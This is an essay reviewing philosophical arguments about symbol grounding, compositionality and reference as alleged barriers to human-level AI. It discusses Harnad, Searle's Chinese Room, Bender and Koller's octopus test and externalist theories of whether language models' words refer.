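# Symbol Grounding and Compositionality as Supposed Barriers to Human-Level AI

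## What the two supposed barriers are

Many researchers in philosophy and cognitive science have considered symbol grounding and compositionality obstacles to human-level artificial intelligence (AI). Symbol grounding is the problem of how a symbol, such as a word, comes to be about something in the world. Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way the parts fit together, determine the meaning of the whole. The related problem is how a mind or a machine combines meanings so that it can understand a sentence nobody has written before, provided it knows the words.

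Each problem became an objection to one of the two main ways of building AI. Critics of programs that manipulate symbols by rule said the symbols were not connected to the world, and critics of neural networks said the networks could not combine parts into structured wholes. Today's language models are neural networks that take in and produce symbols, so they face both objections.

### Symbol systems

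A symbol system manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) assembled this definition from the founding work on computation. The tokens can be scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer. They combine into strings, and the rules are themselves strings of tokens. A person can interpret the whole arrangement systematically, for example by reading the strings as statements about the world.

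Suppose a program holds two lines, PARENT(ANN, BOB) and PARENT(BOB, CARL), and a rule that writes GRANDPARENT(x, z) whenever it finds PARENT(x, y) and PARENT(y, z). The program finds BOB in both lines by matching the letters, and writes GRANDPARENT(ANN, CARL), which is true when read as English. But if someone replaced each word with its own arbitrary squiggle, the program would run the same way, because it uses only the shapes of the words. The rule would also work for any other family, including ones the programmer never had in mind.

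A system is not symbolic merely because its behaviour fits a rule. We can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn the furnace on below 70 degrees", but, as Harnad points out, the thermostat contains no explicit representation of that rule.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture published in 1976, the AI pioneers Newell and Simon set out the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a symbol system built from physical parts has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence would prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough symbol system could be organized to show general intelligence. They acknowledged that the hypothesis could be false and compared it to the cell doctrine in biology.

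The grounding complaint is against the claim of sufficiency. If symbols need something besides symbols, more symbol processing will never be enough. Newell and Simon did require symbols to "designate" things, but only in a weak sense. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Much of the dispute is over whether that amounts to meaning. The claim of necessity implies that a neural network could reach general intelligence only if it implemented a symbol system, which is close to what critics of neural networks later argued.

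### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Everything the network learns is stored in the weights, and nobody writes its rules by hand. A training procedure measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

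A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the dominant design, the transformer. Text goes in as tokens, which here are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. A mechanism called attention then updates each vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to "it". After many layers the vectors reflect a good deal of context, and the model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token:

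P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The token "be" should score highest after "To be or not to". The model writes by picking a likely token, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

After this stage, a model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers add post-training, which uses sample conversations and human rankings of the model's answers. For recent "reasoning" models, post-training also includes problems whose solutions a computer can check. These models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

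### The two complaints

Networks and symbol systems have been competing approaches for most of the history of AI. Networks appeared early, lost out to symbolic AI around 1969 and came back in the 1980s under the name connectionism. Harnad judged in 1990 that symbolic AI did better at formal and language-like tasks and networks at perceiving, moving and learning, but that neither had got much beyond toy problems.

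Stevan Harnad argued that symbols get their meaning from the people who read them, so a machine with nothing but symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Grounding is anything that connects a symbol or an internal state to something other than more symbols. For example, the word "horse" is grounded for a child who learns it at a stable and can afterwards tell horses from donkeys.

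Referential grounding connects a word with the thing it is about, while sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of perceiving and acting. A student who says "Cicero" refers to Cicero, though nobody alive has seen him, so a word can apparently have plenty of referential grounding and very little sensorimotor grounding.

The complaint about networks came from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988). In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they argued that thoughts have reusable parts and that networks, which associate patterns with patterns, do not. They started from two features of human language use. Productivity is the ability to produce and understand indefinitely many new sentences from finite means. For example, "the cat that ate the rat that lived in the house" can always be extended with another clause. Systematicity is a lawful link between abilities. A native speaker who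 understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book might understand only one of them, because each line can be memorized without the rest.

Compositionality is the usual explanation of both. In the standard formulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), an expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is "brown cow", which applies to exactly those things that are both brown and cows.

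Compositionality is less certain than the abilities it is meant to explain. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" will not tell anyone that the man who kicked the bucket is dead, and opponents of compositionality think context shapes meaning far beyond such idioms. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, add that systematic behaviour does not by itself entail a compositional explanation. They distinguish process compositionality, where a speaker really computes the meaning of the whole from the parts, from outcome compositionality, where the behaviour only looks that way. For example, many people have probably just memorized "better late than never" rather than working out its meaning from the words. Outcome compositionality may be enough for an engineer, but not for a psychologist who wants to know how minds work.

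### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Critics make three different claims about AI systems under the names "symbol grounding" and "compositionality". The meaning claim is that a system's states and outputs have no meaning of their own, only what we read into them. The capability claim is that a system of a given kind cannot perform some task, or cannot reach human level, without a breakthrough. The cognitive-model claim is that a system does not work the way human minds do.

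A pocket calculator shows that the meaning claim and the cognitive-model claim can both be true of a system even when the capability claim is false. The "7" on its display presumably means nothing to the calculator, and its circuits do not add the way a schoolchild does. But it is better at long division than nearly everyone, so the capability claim is false for arithmetic.

The philosopher John Searle imagined following rules for answering Chinese messages so well that no Chinese speaker could tell he had no idea what any of them meant. He concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either. Even if he was right, his thought experiment cannot show that a machine's answers will fall short, because he stipulated that the answers were flawless.

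Only the capability claim describes a barrier to human-level performance, but the other two can be premises in an argument for it. Harnad, for example, suspected that missing grounding was part of the reason symbolic AI had achieved so little at human scale. But concluding that a system will fail at a task because its symbols mean nothing requires a further empirical premise linking the two. That premise yields predictions about what ungrounded or unstructured systems will be unable to do, which people can test by building such systems.

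"Human-level" also needs a definition, and we can use Newell and Simon's account of general intelligent action. They defined it as the same scope of intelligence that humans show, meaning that in any real situation the system behaves in ways that suit its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. Millière and Buckner note that language models have matched or beaten people on a great many exams, but exams cover only a narrow part of that scope. A system is at human level in a domain such as mathematics or housework when it handles the range of tasks that competent people handle there, including unfamiliar ones, about as reliably as they do. It is at human level overall when this holds across domains. This standard doesn't depend on how the system does the tasks or what it means by its words.

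### Why test scores mislead in both directions

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying capacity. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that assumes nothing humanlike. For example, a student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics fails despite having it.

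Machines can also do well on tests through their own forms of cheating. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified malignant skin cancers in photographs partly by using the presence of a ruler as a cue, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Another system did well on a test of language inference because certain keywords happened to go with the right answers. A model's training data may also have included the test questions or near copies of them.

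A model's failures on a test can be just as misleading as its successes. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested whether language models track grammatical agreement. They showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to reply with the number of the better sentence. They also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the probability check, so the question had partly measured their ability to answer that kind of question. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models on verb agreement in deeply nested sentences, but Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

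A defender of AI could explain away any failure by saying that something interfered with an ability the model has. This excuse is credible only if one can name the interfering factor, remove it and show that performance recovers, as Lampinen did. Other cases are less clear. Models that solve letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" do worse when the experimenter shuffles the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, while Webb and colleagues blamed the counting that the shuffled version requires.

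Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same allowance for humans. They held that human grammatical competence is unbounded, and that limited memory is why almost nobody can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Part of their evidence was that people do better with more time, or with pencil and paper. Letting a language model write out intermediate steps looks like much the same concession, and it greatly improves the model's performance. Theoretical work shows that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers, and that each step it writes down can extend what it can compute.

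A strange method does not disprove competence either. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a model that has memorized a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general procedure for addition that no human uses. The first model fails on any sum missing from its table. The second model's procedure still works on those sums, which is what matters for the capability claim, although the model would be a poor theory of human arithmetic.

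### What training does not settle

A language model trained to predict the next token may develop other abilities in the process. For example, a model that has to predict the last line of a worked calculation will do better if it can do the calculation, so training may produce that ability even though nobody asked for it. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, and it produced hawks that can see. People often try to settle the debate by arguing that, because developers train language models to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all the models do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of the system.

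Training a model to predict text may or may not teach it to reason. A model that has read thousands of chess games can offer plausible moves without much grasp of chess, and sceptics suspect that a lot of apparent reasoning is interpolation between familiar examples. Researchers can't tell from the training objective alone which outcome occurred, so they have to examine the trained model.

They can do so by carefully testing behaviour and by examining a network's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a feature, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, from that activity. A causal intervention changes the activity to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A probe alone shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity,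 and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

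## The symbol grounding argument

Harnad's 1990 argument starts from a point that nobody disputes, which is that the rules of a symbol system respond only to the shapes of its tokens. He concluded that the tokens mean nothing by themselves, and that human thinking must therefore be more than symbol manipulation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A symbol system manipulates its tokens purely by their shapes.
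2. Inside such a system, symbols connect only to other symbols.
3. Connections among symbols cannot teach a learner who has nothing else what any symbol is about.
4. So the symbols have meaning only for someone outside the system who interprets them.
5. Human thoughts have meaning without an outside interpreter.
6. So human thinking cannot be symbol manipulation alone.

### Testing the premises

Harnad assembled a definition of a symbol system with eight criteria, including arbitrary tokens, explicit rules and a systematic interpretation of the whole. He insisted on all eight because he thought "symbolic" otherwise becomes a loose metaphor.

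Language models seem to fail several of Harnad's criteria for a symbol system. Their rules are not explicit, and their word vectors are not arbitrary, since training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Harnad himself classed neural networks as nonsymbolic. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that his grounding problem also arises for vectors. A network manipulates them solely by their numerical values, and a list of numbers is no more obviously about coconuts than a squiggle is. The paper also argues that language models can overcome the problem, but not merely by using vectors.

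Harnad supported the third premise with two versions of a Chinese–Chinese dictionary example. In the first, you are learning Chinese as a second language, but every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so you never find out what anything means. Harnad called this difficult rather than impossible, because people who decipher ancient languages do something similar, though they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. In the second, you have to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your first language, with no words to translate into and no experience of the things described. Harnad thought this was impossible, and closer to the position of a purely symbolic machine. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses the argument to introduce the idea that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded.

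A critic can agree that nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary and still doubt the general premise. A dictionary contains a line or two about each word, while a language model's training text contains people's descriptions of how nearly everything behaves. *Understanding AI* (2024) defends the view that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world, and that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. Harnad answers that a definition of ten thousand words is still made of words, so making it longer does not help. Such a definition is indeed made only of words, but it doesn't follow that a huge body of text leaves open what its words are about. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question, and intuitions about dictionaries are a poor guide to it.

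The philosopher Jerry Fodor instead replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this left nearly the whole problem unexplained. Many defenders of symbolic AI pictured a self-contained reasoning module that needed only a camera and other equipment attached. But something has to pick out the horses in the camera's images, and how this happens is much of what a theory of cognition should explain.

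Harnad supported the premise that human thoughts have meaning of their own by appealing to what each of us knows at first hand. Few people will deny the premise, but introspection does not reveal what makes it true, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether the same is true of a machine. In his positive proposal, Harnad tried to explain where this meaning comes from.

### From the senses up

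Harnad began with two human abilities, discrimination and identification. Using horses as his example, he described discrimination as telling two horses apart and judging how alike they are, and identification as calling a horse a horse rather than a mule or a donkey.

Harnad proposed that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are inner copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses. A system can superimpose two copies and register how much they differ. These copies are not enough for identification, because they are too numerous and blend into one another. To identify a horse, the system must also learn which features reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. Harnad called the result a categorical representation and suggested that a neural network could acquire it from examples and corrections.

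The name of a category that the system can identify in this way becomes an elementary symbol. Suppose a system has grounded "horse" and "stripes". It can then add a new word by description alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

This string is a symbolic representation, and it inherits its grounding from its parts. Someone who could recognize horses and stripes could use it to identify a zebra the first time they saw one. Harnad thought the rest of language could grow through such combinations. He held that there was "only one viable route from sense to symbols: from the ground up", so nobody could build the symbols first and connect them to the senses later.

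Harnad's group later estimated how many words need direct grounding. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) explains that they treated a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. They counted only words that refer to something, such as nouns and verbs, and left out words like "if". They then looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions. Mathematicians call this a minimum feedback vertex set, because removing it breaks every circle in the graph. For example, if a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader has to learn one of them some other way. The smallest sets contained about 1,000 words, and there were many such sets. Harnad warns that lexicographers write for adults, so these need not be the words children start with, and he expects real learners to ground many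 more than the minimum. Even so, the estimate suggests that a person could learn most of their vocabulary from other words.

Harnad's proposal is awkward in that it still uses behaviour to decide whether symbols have meaning, provided that the behaviour is towards things. By his own account, an iconic representation no more means a horse than a photograph does, and a set of category names is just an "inert taxonomy". Meaning is supposed to appear only once the names combine systematically and the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A sceptic might ask why sorting horses should count when talking about them does not. Harnad's answer is that sorting real horses limits how the system's symbols can be interpreted. If someone claimed that a robot's word "horse" really meant donkeys, we could watch which animals it picked out. He admitted that passing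 this test would not guarantee subjective meaning, but thought it was as close as anyone could hope to get.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle had attacked symbolic AI on related grounds ten years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His example was a set of programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained general information about restaurants. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story, but not to using such programs as tools for studying the mind.

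Searle's Chinese room thought experiment has the same set-up as these programs. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the characters by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the characters he hands back his answers. He would be doing everything the computer does and still understand no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

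According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that if the man memorized the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he would still understand no Chinese. Some critics answered that he would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle found this absurd, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

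That last step assumes what Searle needed to prove. A man who understands no Chinese might be carrying out a process that does understand it, much as a terrible chess player could follow a chess program by hand and produce brilliant moves. Searle complained that his critics were also assuming their conclusion, since their only evidence for the extra understanding was that the answers were right. Both complaints seem fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle was attacking functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not the material that plays the role. Someone's response to the thought experiment therefore depends mostly on whether they already accept functionalism and so expect a system with the right organization to understand.

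The robot reply is closer to Harnad's concerns. In it, the computer controls a robot that sees through a camera, walks and hammers nails. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that cognition involves more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches symbols by their shapes.

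Harnad has to reject this answer, since he thinks that a robot of the right kind could be grounded. In *Language Writ Large*, he replies that Searle can stand in for a computer only because a program is the same program whatever runs it. Seeing and moving depend on the physical parts that do them, so to stand in for the whole robot Searle would also have to be its camera and motors. A man reading slips of paper inside the robot is only one component. This reply seems right, but it shows only that Searle has not ruled out understanding in robots, and it gives no positive reason to think that they have any.

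Searle stipulated that the answers were perfect, so his argument doesn't imply that machines will perform badly, and a language model's success can't refute it. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind until we learned how it worked. He also thought that some machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines, and he held that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain would think too.

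### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned from what a running program understands to what a program could learn from text in the first place. They defined meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, which are whatever speakers use words to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains each pair (e, i) in which people can use expression e to convey intent i. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with a wish about an actual window, and understanding the sentence means recovering that wish from the words. A model that learns only to predict text is given expressions but never intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that it has no way to learn which expressions are paired with which intents.

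"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

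Bender and Koller thought that the octopus could pass for B in small talk. It would do worse if A sent instructions for a coconut catapult and asked for B's experiences and suggestions. Not knowing what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, it could only repeat something B used to say in reply to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A might accept this, but only because she would supply the meaning herself. In their last example, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. They predicted that the octopus would fail here, and that A would notice if she survived long enough.

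Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made a claim about capability. They said a system trained only on form, the observable marks and sounds of language, would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test. They also tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store". GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once without a number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

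These forecasts have done badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current language models often give plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, and they would expect a superintelligent octopus to do even better. A model cannot honestly describe its experience of building a catapult, but it can suggest improvements. The arithmetic forecast failed weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. In May 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

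Bender and Koller have a partial defence. They limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text, and allowed that a model might learn some meaning from data that links text to something else, such as photographs or labels marking that one sentence follows from another. Post-training arguably provides such a link, so the good advice of today's chatbots does not strictly contradict them. Nor do models that answer questions about pictures, because developers usually train these on images and text together, whereas Bender and Koller had imagined a model given text and photographs with nothing to connect the two. GPT-3's arithmetic is harder to reconcile with their claim, since it came from text prediction.

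Another of Bender and Koller's examples suggests what went wrong. They imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, and then asking it to run a program. They thought this would be impossible, since the code does not show what programs do when they run. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed, but replied that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. That requirement looks too strong, because working out the answers helps a model predict the text of unit tests, as it does with worked calculations, even if no one has told the model what a unit test is. Ordinary text is full of similar material, such as accounts of failed recipes and bear attacks.

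The argument that the octopus would fail also had a gap. Bender and Koller noted that people constantly say new things, and inferred that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This follows only if memorizing is the only alternative to grasping meaning in their sense. An octopus that had worked out from text how sticks, ropes and bears behave could answer a new question without having stored the reply. The story makes this hard to imagine because its octopus has overheard only two people chatting, while a language model has been trained on much of what people have written about weapons and wild animals. Bender and Koller answered that the amount of text makes no difference. That may be true of meaning as they defined it, but the amount of text makes an enormous difference to the quality of the advice.

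Bender and Koller were more cautious about translation. Researchers had recently built systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. The same reply could be made about any task. It protects the claim that models do not grasp meaning, but each use concedes that this is no barrier to the task in question. These systems also bear on Harnad's dictionary argument. He said codebreakers succeeded because of their first language and their experience of the world, but these systems match up two languages without any experience of the world. They still connect words only to other words, so they do not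 refute his argument about learning a first language from a dictionary alone.

### What Harnad expected

Harnad distinguishes two levels of the Turing test. A machine passes T2 if nobody can tell its use of words from a normal person's. To pass T3, it must also match a person's ability to recognize, handle and act on the things it talks about, so it has to be a robot. ChatGPT is a candidate only for T2.

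In 1990 Harnad followed Searle in supposing that an ungrounded program might pass a text-only test in Chinese, and asked what this would prove. But he also suspected that missing grounding had held symbolic AI back, which suggests that he expected ungrounded machines to fall well short of people. In *Language Writ Large*, which he wrote as a conversation with GPT-4, he doubts that anyone can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT does with text alone, but he still denies that it understands. The success of language models therefore counts against his earlier suspicion, but not against his argument about meaning.

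Harnad's explanation begins with the people who wrote the training text. He contrasts direct grounding, in which a learner finds out by trial and error how to tell one kind of thing from another, with indirect grounding, in which somebody describes the difference. A castaway on an island of mushrooms can learn which ones are edible by eating them, or can be told by someone who knows. Being told helps only if the castaway already knows what the words in the description refer to, though the teacher doesn't need to know what they refer to. A textbook can teach people about mushrooms even though nothing is grounded for the textbook, and Harnad thinks language models are in the same position, depending entirely on the grounding of the people whose words they learned from.

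That explains why a model's words are useful to us, but not how it produces such good ones. Harnad offers what he calls hunches about "benign biases", regularities in language that show up only in enormous quantities of text and steer a model towards sensible output. Neither the word "cat" nor the sentence "The cat is on the mat" looks like what it describes, but the overall pattern of what people say and don't say might resemble the world in ways that only a system with a vast database could detect. Another hunch comes from studies of category learning. After people learn a difficult distinction, such as that between cancerous and healthy cells, members of the same category look slightly more alike to them and members of different categories slightly less alike. Neural networks develop a similar separation in their internal representations, and Harnad wonders whether this partly makes up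 for a model's lack of senses. He also borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's conjecture that some sentences never occur because nobody could think them, in which case human text would reflect the laws of thought.

Harnad does not test any of these ideas. The one about resemblance is also risky for him, because it is close to what his opponents believe. *Understanding AI* treats text's resemblance to the world as a reason to credit models with some understanding, while Harnad uses it to explain why they do well without any. He insists that the biases only constrain what a model says and never connect its words to anything but other words. But if text preserves enough of the world's structure to support good answers about sticks and bears, then having only words limits a model less than the dictionary example suggested.

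### Circumventing the problem or cheating

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models do not solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it. They compare two routes by which a person with a question can arrive at claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults and interprets what others have written. On the machine route, the person writes a prompt, the model returns a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. Humans also have a direct connection to the world through experience, and the machine route has none. The authors count the model's output as sound for a question h when

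P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's answer. P_human(h) is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. Suppose someone asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the sources list light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. If it adds soil, it makes a claim outside P_human(h), and Floridi and colleagues define such a claim as a hallucination.

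Some proponents of the symbol grounding argument distinguish three kinds of grounding: perceiving and acting on things, receiving reliable information from them, and belonging to a community whose members can ask one another for reasons. In their view, human writers have all three, and their texts carry the results. A model that recombines the patterns in those texts inherits these results without being grounded itself, and human readers supply the meaning of what it writes.

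The mathematics clarifies this position but adds little support for it. Floridi and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the machine route lacks a connection to the world, and critics dispute that assumption. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for instance, argue that training can give some of a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. Floridi and colleagues answer that any such tracking depends on grounding already present in the text. The tracking probably does originate there, but people also get much of their knowledge from others, as when they learn that Paris is the capital of France because somebody tells them.

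Their standard of soundness is also a poor measure of ability. A model that refuses every question counts as perfectly sound, since the empty set is a subset of every set. A model that discovered a truth that nobody could have derived from existing sources would, by definition, be hallucinating.

Harnad replied in December 2025, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He agreed that language models are parasitic on human text but thought "circumvent" was too kind a word for what he called cheating. They pass T2, he wrote, by extracting patterns from nearly everything people have written. Harnad believes that Turing, who did not explicitly consider this possibility, would have dismissed it as using a superhuman set of crib notes. He also thought the paper he was answering gave too thin an account of experience. In his view, grounding requires doing the right thing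 with the right kind of thing and learning from mistakes, so receiving sensory input and naming it would not be enough.

The charge of cheating is serious if the aim is to explain how people think, since people manage with far less text, but it matters much less for what machines can do. Crib notes help a student only with the questions they cover. A model that handles new questions about as well as old ones has something better than notes, regardless of how it acquired it. Harnad also grants that models pass T2, so he can no longer claim that a machine needs grounding to converse at a human level.

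The remaining claim is about T3. If symbols can be grounded only from the senses up, engineers should not be able to build human-level robots by training a model on text and then attaching cameras and arms. This claim can be tested by trying to build such robots, unlike the claim that a model's words mean nothing.

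## Whether a language model's words can refer to things

Whether a language model can mean anything by its words depends on what gives words their meaning, which philosophers disagree about. When a model writes "Paris is in France", "Paris" refers to the city according to some theories but not others. Even people who agree completely about how the model works and what it can do may disagree about whether its words refer to anything.

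### Names and their histories

Suppose some ants crawling through sand trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" by chance, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) borrowed the ants from the philosopher Hilary Putnam and asked whether a language model that writes this sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke.

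Luke can refer to Peano even if he knows almost nothing about him. Suppose the only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano is the false one, so that his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, as philosophers long held, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true, but it is plainly false. Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that a name refers through its history. Somebody gives a thing a name, other people pick the name up, and later uses refer to that thing because a chain of speakers leads back to it.

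Putnam made similar arguments about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have made a mistake, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam thought such speakers defer to experts who know the difference. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids. Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

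Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. In the grounding argument, a model's training text is just strings of symbols, but those strings have histories that link them to things. On Kripke's theory, a speaker can refer to something without knowing the history of its name or having any contact with it beyond the name. If a person can refer to something after reading one sentence about it, then lack of experience can't disqualify a model trained on the same sentence. They argue that the important question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and they do not claim to have settled it.

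They end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him reply. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept him as a member of our speech community and take his words to refer. The case is good evidence that reference doesn't require ordinary sensory experience of the things referred to. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, and that may be why we readily count him as a speaker.

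### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke added a condition that poses a problem for this argument. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If a woman reads about Napoleon and gives the name to her cat, she breaks the chain, and her "Napoleon" refers to the cat. The philosopher Gary Ostertag has objected that language models may be unable to form the required intention.

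Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very sophisticated. Small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or speech communities, so a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use names as everyone else does. They leave open whether a model could have even this intention.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states like ours and argues that their words refer anyway. As Millière and Buckner explain his argument, Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. A model's design also does this, since developers build models to reproduce the patterns of use in their training text. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the condition entirely. She points to cases where people refer involuntarily, and to children's competence with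 language, and concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass reference along. This standard seems to allow a parrot to refer to Napoleon by repeating his name, which some philosophers will count against it.

Other philosophers hold that meaning requires intentions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models cannot plausibly have the right kind, and that deferring to a linguistic community is no substitute. Pepp explains this dispute well in a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, by distinguishing "subjectivist" meaning, which comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, from "consumerist" meaning, which comes from the language itself. She argues that human speech has both kinds, while a model's output has only the consumerist kind. If she is right, the sceptics have noticed a real difference between models and people, but they are wrong to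 conclude that the output means nothing.

### Photocopiers and new names

We already accept that machines can produce words that refer to things. If a photocopier accidentally copies a page from a biography of Shakespeare, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative meaning, because it depends on what the biographer meant. They use the concept to develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, are technologies for passing on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own.

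An obvious difficulty is that photocopiers only copy, while language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer by comparing language models with a program that copies single words at random from its training text. The program might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. Each word would have a derivative meaning, but nothing would connect the words into a meaningful sentence. A language model is different because whether its output is intelligible depends on whether its training text is, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit both its coherence and the meanings of its words from people, without the model having a mind.

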